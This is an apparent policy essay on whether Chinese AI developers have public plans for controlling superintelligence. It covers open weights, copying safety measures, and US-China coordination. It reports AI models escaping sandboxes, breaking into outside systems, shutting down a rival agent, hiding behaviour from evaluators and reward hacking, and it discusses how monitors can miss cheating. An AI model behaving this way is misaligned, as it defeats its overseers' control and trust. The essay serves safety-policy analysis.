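| Regulators delay a Chinese model because it evaded its developer's controls | Extreme risk |
| The agent standard covers systems that companies use only internally, even if this slows adoption | Extreme risk |
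| Regulators punish political errors but do nothing about sandbox escapes | Stability |
| Strong warnings cluster before summits and fade when talks stall | Diplomacy |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British testing sandbox in August, so there is already an occasion for the second and fourth of these. If Chinese regulators make Moonshot fix the problem and say so publicly, outsiders will learn more from that than from another speech about human control.

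The evidence so far suggests that stability is the first priority and that concern about extreme risk is real but secondary. Diplomacy explains the timing and tone of some public statements well, but it alone cannot explain why, in 2024, Chinese standards writers described AI seeking power and then expanded the description in each of the next two years, in technical documents that few foreigners read. Concern about extreme risk has not yet made officials accept a slower pace, though. At the Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen spoke, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI. But Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting, which someone indifferent to the danger would have little reason to want.

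Matt Sheehan of Carnegie offers a way to reconcile the first two readings. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing handled the internet in the order "control, harness, govern", first dealing with political speech, then spreading the technology through the economy, and only later addressing wider harms. With AI, he puts the control phase between 2021 and 2023 and thinks the govern phase is just beginning. When Sheehan asked people involved in the 2025 safety framework about risks like loss of control, they told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. If he is right, an observer who looked only at the control-phase rules would conclude that Beijing cares only about censorship, and that conclusion would be out of date within a few years.

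### What silence shows: an illustrative calculation

DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no strategy for controlling superintelligence. Their silence is weaker evidence that they have no plan if companies with plans would often keep them private.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate the behaviour of any real company. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has a plan. If it has one, it stays silent 80% of the time, perhaps because it sees no benefit in publishing. If it has no plan, it stays silent 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it publishes something empty and calls it a plan. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent company has a plan:

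P(plan | silence) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 500 have a plan, and 400 of those are silent. Of the 500 without a plan, 495 are silent. That makes 895 silent companies, 400 of which have a plan, so a company's silence lowers the estimated chance that it has a plan only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

Now suppose the company normally publishes its methods in detail, so that if it had a plan it would stay silent only 30% of the time. Then 150 of the 500 companies with a plan are silent, along with the same 495 without one, and the chance that a silent company has a plan falls to 150 in 645, or about 23%. Silence is fairly strong evidence against a plan when a company usually publishes its methods.

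The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began with a 20% chance that the company had a plan would end at about 17% in the first case and 7% in the second. Starting below 50% is reasonable because nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, and no customer is paying for the work of writing a plan.

Publication is much more informative than silence, as long as empty plans are rare. With the first set of numbers, 100 companies with a plan publish it and five without one publish something anyway, so a company that publishes has a 95% chance of having a real plan. If empty plans became an easy way to look responsible, and 75 of the 500 companies without a plan published one, that chance would drop to 57%. Readers would then have to rely on the five tests to tell a real plan from an empty one.

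### Why a company with a plan might keep quiet

Some explanations for a company's silence make it more likely that a hidden plan exists, while others only explain why there may be no plan. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like excuses for the company.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must report on the safety of their models to the EU's AI Office, keep detailed records for at least ten years, and log every change to their frameworks. China has no comparable duty to publish, so the lack of a published safety framework is weaker evidence that a company has none if the company is Chinese than if it is in San Francisco.

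The comparison helps Chinese companies less on superintelligence. These laws don't require a company to explain how it would align a system far beyond human ability, yet Western companies have voluntarily published parts of such an explanation. But the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy for controlling AGI at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind either, so the lack of one does not set a Chinese company apart.

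Confidential filings could also contain some planning. Chinese developers submit safety information to the CAC that the public never sees. The EU's system is similar, since its signatories send much of what they write to the AI Office. But Chinese filings are mainly about content, so there is little reason to expect an alignment plan in one. If a company had told regulators how it keeps a self-improving model under control, it would more likely have done so in a private meeting.

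Political caution is a more complicated reason. Lee argues that Chinese companies worry less about a future capability threshold than about breaking content rules, which can endanger the whole business. Publishing a plan would also carry risks. A company that listed the conditions under which it would halt training might seem to side with the Americans whom the foreign ministry had just accused of fearmongering. The Future of Life Institute also asks companies to explain who would control a superintelligent system, and a Chinese executive could hardly do that without writing about the Party.

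But Duff's study suggests that the sensitive subject is politics rather than AI. Most of his sources summarised the warnings about AI faithfully. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Duff attributes the omissions mainly to self-censorship by writers and editors. Tang Jie has written about superalignment without apparent trouble, and in November Z.ai helped to publish a risk framework for open-weight models. Political caution could explain why a company would leave a chapter out of its plan, but it doesn't explain why the company would leave out the method, the tests or the person in charge.

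Failing to answer a survey is weak evidence of anything. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four companies that ignored the 2026 questionnaire: Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American xAI and the French Mistral. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) received answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then known, but none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. Anthropic had published its first safety framework in 2023, so it had something to report. Two silences from the same company are also not always separate pieces of evidence. If DeepSeek has a rule against discussing safety with outsiders, that rule would explain both its unanswered surveys and its missing framework.

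Some reasons for silence suggest that a company has no plan. Sheehan thinks Chinese companies do less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American companies because complying with government rules takes so much of their effort. American companies have historically faced few such rules. A company in that position is silent about superintelligence because it hasn't had time to work on it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". A company that waits for instructions will have no plan until someone tells it to write one, so the starting estimate of the probability that it has one should be well below 50%.

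### DeepSeek's habit of publishing

DeepSeek is the hardest case because it is usually so open. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model described the architecture, the training method and the number of processor hours used. A month later, its paper on the reasoning model R1 included a section on approaches its researchers had tried without success. A company that publishes its failures might also be willing to publish a page on controlling its future models. That supports something like the 30% figure, and a low estimate of the chance that DeepSeek has a plan.

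Publishing a training method is a different decision from publishing a safety plan. A published method attracts admirers and recruits, and shows competitors how good the company's engineers are. A published safety plan gives outsiders reason to ask whether the company is following it, and might require the company to discuss matters on which, according to the 2025 Reuters report, Beijing wanted DeepSeek to stay quiet.

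Some direct evidence also suggests that DeepSeek's openness does not extend to safety. Lee cites a report that the company tests its models for frontier risks internally and does not publish the results. Such tests don't show that DeepSeek has a plan, since a developer could run them for years without deciding what to do about a bad result. But if the report is right, DeepSeek has already done safety work without publishing it, which makes its silence about a plan less surprising than its technical papers would suggest.

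A reasonable figure for DeepSeek therefore lies between the two in the example. If it would keep a plan quiet 60% of the time, its silence would lower a 50% chance that it has one to about 38%. Someone who gives more weight to its small staff, or to the absence of any published alignment research, would start from a lower estimate and so end with a lower one. DeepSeek could change the estimate substantially by publishing the tests it has reportedly already run and stating which result would have stopped a release.

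## What a missing plan means for the technology

DeepSeek may have a private plan for controlling superhuman AI, but if the plan has a mistake in it, nobody outside the company can point it out. The argument that missing public plans make the technology more dangerous has four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to build dangerous systems.
2. Aligning such systems needs work done beforehand.
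3. Outsiders can't check or improve a plan they can't read.
4. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Each of these is open to a reasonable objection. One could also object to the whole argument on the grounds that a company months behind its rivals can copy the methods they publish and needs no plan of its own.

### How close is close enough?

Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, it scored just behind GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Most estimates put the gap between Chinese and American developers longer, at six to eight months, but by any of these estimates a Chinese developer reaches a given level within a year of an American one.

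Dangerous behaviour has sometimes followed faster than that. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British testing sandbox in August.

Benchmarks may overstate how close Chinese developers are to superintelligence. If the remaining progress takes enormous computing power, the chip shortage could leave them years behind. American plans would then matter far more than Chinese ones, which is a good reason to worry about OpenAI's plan first. But a company that builds superintelligence later could also lose control of it. If Alibaba built a superhuman model two years after OpenAI, it would still have to control that model, and it would have had two more years to prepare.

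### Does safety improve by itself?

Anthropic's experience suggests that models don't become better behaved as they become more capable, which weakens the case for waiting to plan. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and the Mythos 5 model forcibly shut down a rival agent. The model also hid undesirable behaviour from evaluators. Testers had designed these conditions to provoke bad behaviour, and the new rating is still low. But Anthropic, which has published more safety research than any other company in the Future of Life Institute's count, became less confident about its models.

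Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It uses benchmarks to score each model for capability and for safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. If two models are equally good at finding flaws in software, but one refuses most malicious requests and the other refuses hardly any, the second has the higher risk index.

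Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, since a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. In its platform's first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025, only four models scored above 80 on an honesty test called MASK, and 30% scored below 50.

That report also found that the highest risk index for loss of control rose 50% in a year, compared with 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Models trained to reason at length scored far higher than others on capability but about the same on safety, which is fairly good evidence that safety does not automatically improve with capability.

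| Models | Developer | Risk index over the year to autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude | OpenAI, Anthropic | Low throughout, in all four areas |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax | Early spikes, then declines for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Steep rise for biological risks |
| Grok | xAI | Sharp rise for loss of control |

The results don't divide neatly by country, since xAI is American and three of the four Chinese model families improved, though only in areas of misuse. On a test of 31 ways to jailbreak a model, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80.

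*AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 while safeguards against loss of control did not, so the two trends diverged further. One likely reason is that developers get complaints about misuse. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent causes a scandal, but an agent may misreport its own work for months before anyone notices.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and in August it reported a severalfold rise in the risk indices. Some of that rise could come from the new version, because changing the tests can move an index even if the models stay the same. The index also rises when a model becomes more capable and its safety score doesn't change, so a higher figure doesn't mean that a developer became careless.

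Besides the usual problem that models may recognise a test, the method measures refusals only in the model as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals. Open-weight and closed models had similar average safety scores in the 2025 report, but those scores probably overstate how safe the open-weight models are.

In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan published newer results on how often agents cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of completing the task. Over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, as was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. Google DeepMind has published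 one of the most detailed accounts of how to make AGI safe, so publishing an approach evidently doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model.

Some critics think alignment is the wrong thing to prepare. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes warnings about existential risk from AI as sincere but mistaken. It presents AI as an amplifier of existing risks and objects to treating AI-assisted bioterrorism, for example, as an alignment problem. It favours strengthening society's defences instead, citing a 2019 estimate that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost most countries only $1 or $2 per person a year.

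They are right about misuse, especially misuse of open-weight models. Vaccines and repaired software protect people whichever model an attacker uses, even if someone has removed its safety training. But these defences do little about a system that goes wrong inside Z.ai's own training loop, where Z.ai's engineers are the first people able to stop it.

### What outsiders can do with a document

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each framework against a long list of criteria and quotes the passages behind each score. One developer scored 50% for its system for tracking risks because it monitored only its models' capabilities. It scored 0% on assigning someone to challenge management's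 decisions about risk, because its framework didn't mention such a role.

The developer can act on both criticisms, and other companies can read them and avoid the same gaps. Outsiders can't criticize Z.ai's internal strategy in the same way. It might also not provide for someone who can challenge management, and Z.ai's staff might not have noticed.

Outsiders can check a company without the public seeing anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has assessed the risks of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considers repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its release. Companies that train their models to improve themselves could benefit most from these repeated assessments, because much of the danger arises before release.

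So the third premise is too strong if it means that every plan must be public. A Chinese developer could keep its plan confidential and show it to independent experts who are free to publish their conclusions, but someone outside the developer has to read it.

Publishing a plan also doesn't stop a company from changing it, but it lets outsiders notice the change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

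### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. Tse and colleagues, whose risk framework Concordia AI and Z.ai published together, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the correction only helps people who install it.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world. When thousands of applications run on a few base models, a weakness in one model can make all the applications built on it fail together.

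Removing a large model's safeguards takes skill and computing power, which should limit the number of people who try. But Tse and colleagues point out that a single professional team could remove them and publish the resulting model for ordinary users to download. They also cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more its behavior differs with and without safeguards. Some developers have instead tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have defeated leading methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples.

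An open-weight developer such as DeepSeek cannot switch its model off after release, so it has to do its alignment work beforehand. This makes a plan more valuable to DeepSeek than to a company that keeps control of its model.

Defenders of open release reply that only the added risk counts, and that one more release changes little if an attacker can already get similar help from another model. This is a sound way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a series of releases because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each make attackers 2% more capable, the total increase is about 22%, even though no single developer did anything alarming.

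The case against open weights is weaker for loss of control, since a superintelligence that escaped from its developer's servers would not need anyone to publish its weights. Open release matters most if a model seems safe but turns out not to be, because the developer could take a closed model offline for everyone, or nearly everyone, the day it found out, but could not do the same with an open one.

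### Can a follower copy its way to safety?

A developer in second place has an advantage because the leader meets each new danger first, pays for the research and often publishes what it learns. DeepSeek has a small staff and might do more good by applying Anthropic's methods well than by inventing worse ones. If Chinese teams reproduce proven results within months, as Tencent's Yao Shunyu says, they may be able to do the same with safety results.

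The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in shows how this could work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company rebuilt its research systems after the incident. OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A developer six to eight months behind would reach the level of OpenAI's July models between January and March 2027, so it would have two to four months to read the post and build something similar.

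An average lag across many benchmarks is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Kimi K3 got out of its sandbox three months before OpenAI published, sooner than the average lag would suggest.

Some safety measures are also much easier to copy than others.

| Measure | Can a follower copy it? |
|---|---|
| Training techniques | Mostly, with some adaptation |
| Sandboxes and network barriers | The design, but each company has to test its own |
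| Monitoring of internal models | The idea, but the monitor has to suit the model |
| Staff expertise and safety culture | Slowly, by hiring and practice |
| Decisions to stop | No |

Training techniques transfer most easily from one developer to another. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, added its safety training to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese companies also develop some of these techniques themselves. In October, *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's method for making its agents do less reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan measures.

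The techniques available to copy don't yet solve the problem for the companies that invented them, so a follower that copied them perfectly would have the same trouble. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Most are not known to have done any harm, and companies that run hundreds of thousands of tests will find many failures even at a low rate. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial test in which it could not otherwise finish the task. Still, some executives and researchers had limited confidence that they could prevent all such behaviour.

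Developers can trust a sandbox only as far as they have tried to break it. OpenAI has its strongest models try to reach the internet and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Z.ai would have to run the same tests on its own cluster with its own strongest model, and repeat them for each generation, because a sandbox that contained GLM-5.3 might not contain its successor.

Monitoring is harder to copy from another developer. OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and they catch more cheating when the model writes out its intention to cheat. Whether a model writes this out depends partly on how it was trained. A monitor that works well on OpenAI's models could therefore miss most of the cheating by a Chinese model that reasons differently, and the only way to find out is to test the monitor on that model during training. Z.ai says it already logs and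 analyses its staff's use of its models, which it could build on.

Expertise can move between companies when people do, as Yao did when he left OpenAI for Tencent, but culture is harder to transfer. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch and resigned in protest. Robinson wants people to look beyond specific rules and new laws and talk about culture. thezvi concludes that rules fail without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get round them will find a way. If OpenAI's safety documents didn't produce that culture at OpenAI, they are unlikely to produce it at companies in Beijing or Hangzhou.

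A developer can't copy another developer's decision to stop. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). It also paused training of its most capable models until stronger safeguards were in place. Those decisions depended on results for particular models and on people with the authority to act on them. Alibaba can read about the decisions, but it can't learn from them whether Qwen3.8-Max would have passed the same tests.

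Competition may even encourage a trailing developer to keep going when the leader stops. If OpenAI stopped for three months and Z.ai continued, a seven-month lag would shrink to about four months. Z.ai would then have a commercial reason to treat a warning as a chance to catch up, unless it had already written down what would make it stop.

### When the follower catches up

Copying works only while somebody else is ahead, and companies such as Z.ai are trying hard to change that.

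As a developer catches up with the leading company, it can rely less on copying the leader's fixes. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the leader takes eight months from encountering a new problem to publishing a tested fix. A developer ten months behind has the fix by the time it needs it. A developer four months behind has the problem for four months before the fix is published, and one that has drawn level gets no help.

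Self-improvement makes the timing less predictable. If a model speeds up the research behind its successor, a follower might make in weeks the progress that took the leader months, and the leader's fix would arrive too late. The follower's system may also differ from the leader's by then. Z.ai trains its models in environments that earlier GLM models built, so its models could develop a flaw that no American company has seen.

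Following the leading companies' research could still be a respectable plan if a company wrote it down. DeepSeek could name the published methods it will adopt and the person who checks whether they work on its models. It would also have to say what happens if its next model reaches a dangerous level before anyone has published a way to handle it. A promise to hold that model back until a fix exists would fit on a page and answer most of this objection. Without that promise, DeepSeek would be relying on other companies to publish a fix in time.

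### Open models as research material

Open release also helps alignment researchers. Tse and colleagues explain that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's weights. A company that offers its model only as a service doesn't give outsiders that access. With the weights, a university group can train a hidden aim into a copy of a Qwen model, give the copy to colleagues who don't know the aim, and see whether their methods find it. The group doesn't need Alibaba's permission, and other groups can repeat the experiment.

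A Chinese developer with open weights and no plan may contribute more to alignment than a closed developer with a vague plan, because outsiders can at least examine its models. This is the best argument against asking Chinese companies to stop publishing their models.

Weights alone have limits as research material, though. Most releases leave out the training data and code, so researchers can study a model's aims but not easily trace where they came from. Running a model as large as GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, also takes more hardware than many university groups have. Outsiders also see only finished models, so if something went wrong halfway through a month of self-improvement at Alibaba, they would have nothing to study until the company released the result.

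If alignment researchers have to wait until a model's weights are published, everyone else gets the weights at the same time. Tse and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release and then widening access in stages, which would keep much of the research benefit while the developer can still change its mind. Z.ai already let security partners test GLM-5.3 early. It could do the same for alignment researchers with its next model and wait for their results before publishing the weights.

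## What a missing plan means for agreements between countries

If Z.ai delayed its next model so researchers could test it, a rival that didn't wait could use the delay to get ahead. Governments have the same problem. The United States and China might both prefer AI to develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and still race because each expects the other to.

### The assurance problem

Game theorists call this an assurance problem. In the invented example below, each country either holds its developers back or lets them race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

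| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, its average payoffs are:

hold back: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

race: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better only when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which means p must be above two-thirds. At 80%, the expected payoff is 3.2 for holding back and 2.8 for racing. At 60%, it is 2.4 for holding back and 2.6 for racing. Two governments that each put the other's chance of holding back at 60% will therefore both race and get 2, although both wanted the outcome worth 4 and neither lied about it.

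Trust helps here because a government gains less from racing alone than from mutual restraint. If the payoff for racing alone were 5, a government would race even if it were certain the other side would hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that he thinks the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real. But he doubts that China would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" by crossing some threshold of superintelligence, and says nuclear security specialists find that idea hard to accept. What each side expects the other to do matters more when there is less to gain from reaching superintelligence alone.

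A public plan that outsiders can check could raise p. Suppose American officials start at 50%. They believe that if Beijing were ready to hold back, China's leading developers would publish such plans 60% of the time, and that if Beijing meant to race, they would do so only 20% of the time. When the plans appear, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

At 75%, holding back is worthwhile. If nobody could check the plans, a country that meant to race would publish one almost as often as one that meant to hold back, so a published plan would hardly change the estimate.

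With the same numbers, silence lowers the estimate to 33%. That is probably too low, because companies have many reasons to keep quiet. But even if silence were not evidence either way, the estimate would stay at 50% and the government would still race. Officials in Washington whose job is to prepare for the worst can also assume that no test result would make a Chinese company stop, and their counterparts in Beijing can assume that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back.

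Checking also reduces the need for trust. If a government could detect cheating within weeks, it would resume work sooner and lose less by having held back alone. If the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 1, the required probability that the other side will also hold back falls from two-thirds to a half.

### Conditional offers and angry replies

American companies have made their restraint depend on their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would support a pause if the other leading developers stopped too. Anthropic's revised scaling policy also commits it to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. That condition is reasonable, since a company with a long lead risks less by waiting. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, so a Chinese competitor can't predict when the commitment will apply.

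In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face incident. His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone.
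2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei acknowledged in his essay that pacing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. His condition for a slowdown was that it must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

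Beijing replied within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development before negotiating a slowdown, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). The editorial also objected to the chip restrictions, the campaign against distillation and tighter security against the theft of model weights.

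Some Chinese experts told Qi (2026) that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to race shared the aim of containing China (*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

These replies are poor evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown on equal terms, because Beijing was responding to Amodei's proposal, which would have kept China behind. If being kept in second place lowered the value of mutual restraint for China from 4 to 3, China's payoff from holding back would be 3p. That is never more than the 2 + p it would get from not holding back, so no amount of trust would make the deal attractive.

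Anthropic argues the opposite, that America is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in computing power. A country that can't win a race has more reason to negotiate, but it also needs to expect something from the deal. Chip restrictions would therefore work better as a bargaining tool if America said which ones it might relax in return for verifiable restraint from China.

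### "China won't slow down"

Thompson often hears an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't slow down.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But anyone who accepts that racing could end in loss of control has less reason to insist on matching China, because being first is worth little to a country that can't control what it has built. If this danger takes one point off both racing payoffs in the example, holding back becomes worthwhile when the other side is more than one-third likely to do the same, down from two-thirds.

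Whether America can slow down alone depends on how much it slows down. Most estimates put its lead over China at six to eight months. In September, Donald Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If any of these figures is right, America could spend a few more weeks testing a model without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race so little that it isn't clear which side it would help.

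The premise is a stronger argument against a long slowdown. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research. If America worked at half speed for a year while China kept its pace, America would lose about six months of its lead, which might be nearly all of it. But Chinese companies might slow down too. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers, and a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down.

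Some evidence supports the claim that China won't slow down. Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. But this is how Chinese companies act while American companies race. In an assurance problem, a country that would gladly hold back if others did still races when it expects them to race, so its conduct during the race isn't evidence of what it would do under an agreement.

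A Chinese official could make the same argument about America, citing its refusal to slow AI development as the reason for China's own, and would have good quotations to support it. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because America would lose its edge over China.

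Chinese developers' lack of alignment plans is weaker evidence than it seems that they will never slow down. A company might slow down without a plan if its government ordered it to, or keep racing despite having an excellent one. American developers have no complete plan either, and hardly anyone concludes from this that they will never slow down.

The lack of a published plan removes evidence that might count against the third premise. If Alibaba published the test result that would halt one of its self-improvement runs, outsiders could watch for that result and see whether the company stopped. Without a published rule, an American official who is sure that no Chinese company would ever stop has no such evidence to explain away.

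### The official talks

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to their being staffed by generalists, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told Axios in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* that China used the talks mostly to gather information about the United States. She said she would believe in new talks when China sent technical experts.

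Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Guo said they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This protocol concerns misuse and would not address a model that escapes from its developer.

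*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports several proposals from Chinese experts for a broader agenda. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested assessing cross-border risks, including loss of control over AI agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not accept compliance rules that America had defined alone.

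Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a further exchange by November and a communication channel for incidents, according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News reported that China's foreign ministry also announced a mechanism for incidents and a dialogue in November.

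The dialogue's name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China respected America's choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Someone who read only the White House fact sheet could easily conclude that Beijing had agreed to negotiate about superintelligence itself.

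On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the incident channel agreed in September was not yet working in mid-November, and that the two sides still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

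When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

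Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the most specific result of the November meeting, but no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also concerns when armed forces may rely on AI, so a developer could lose control of a civilian system without violating it.

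Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He may be right about a treaty, but an incident line requires much less of either government, because neither has to slow down or reveal how its best models work.

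### Do governments need company plans?

A company's plan might seem to matter little, because states would make and enforce any agreement. Beijing could order Alibaba to stop a training run whether or not Alibaba had written its own rule for stopping. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports part of this view, concluding that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, particularly rules on AI development in data centres. For example, an inspector can count a company's chips without reading any of its documents.

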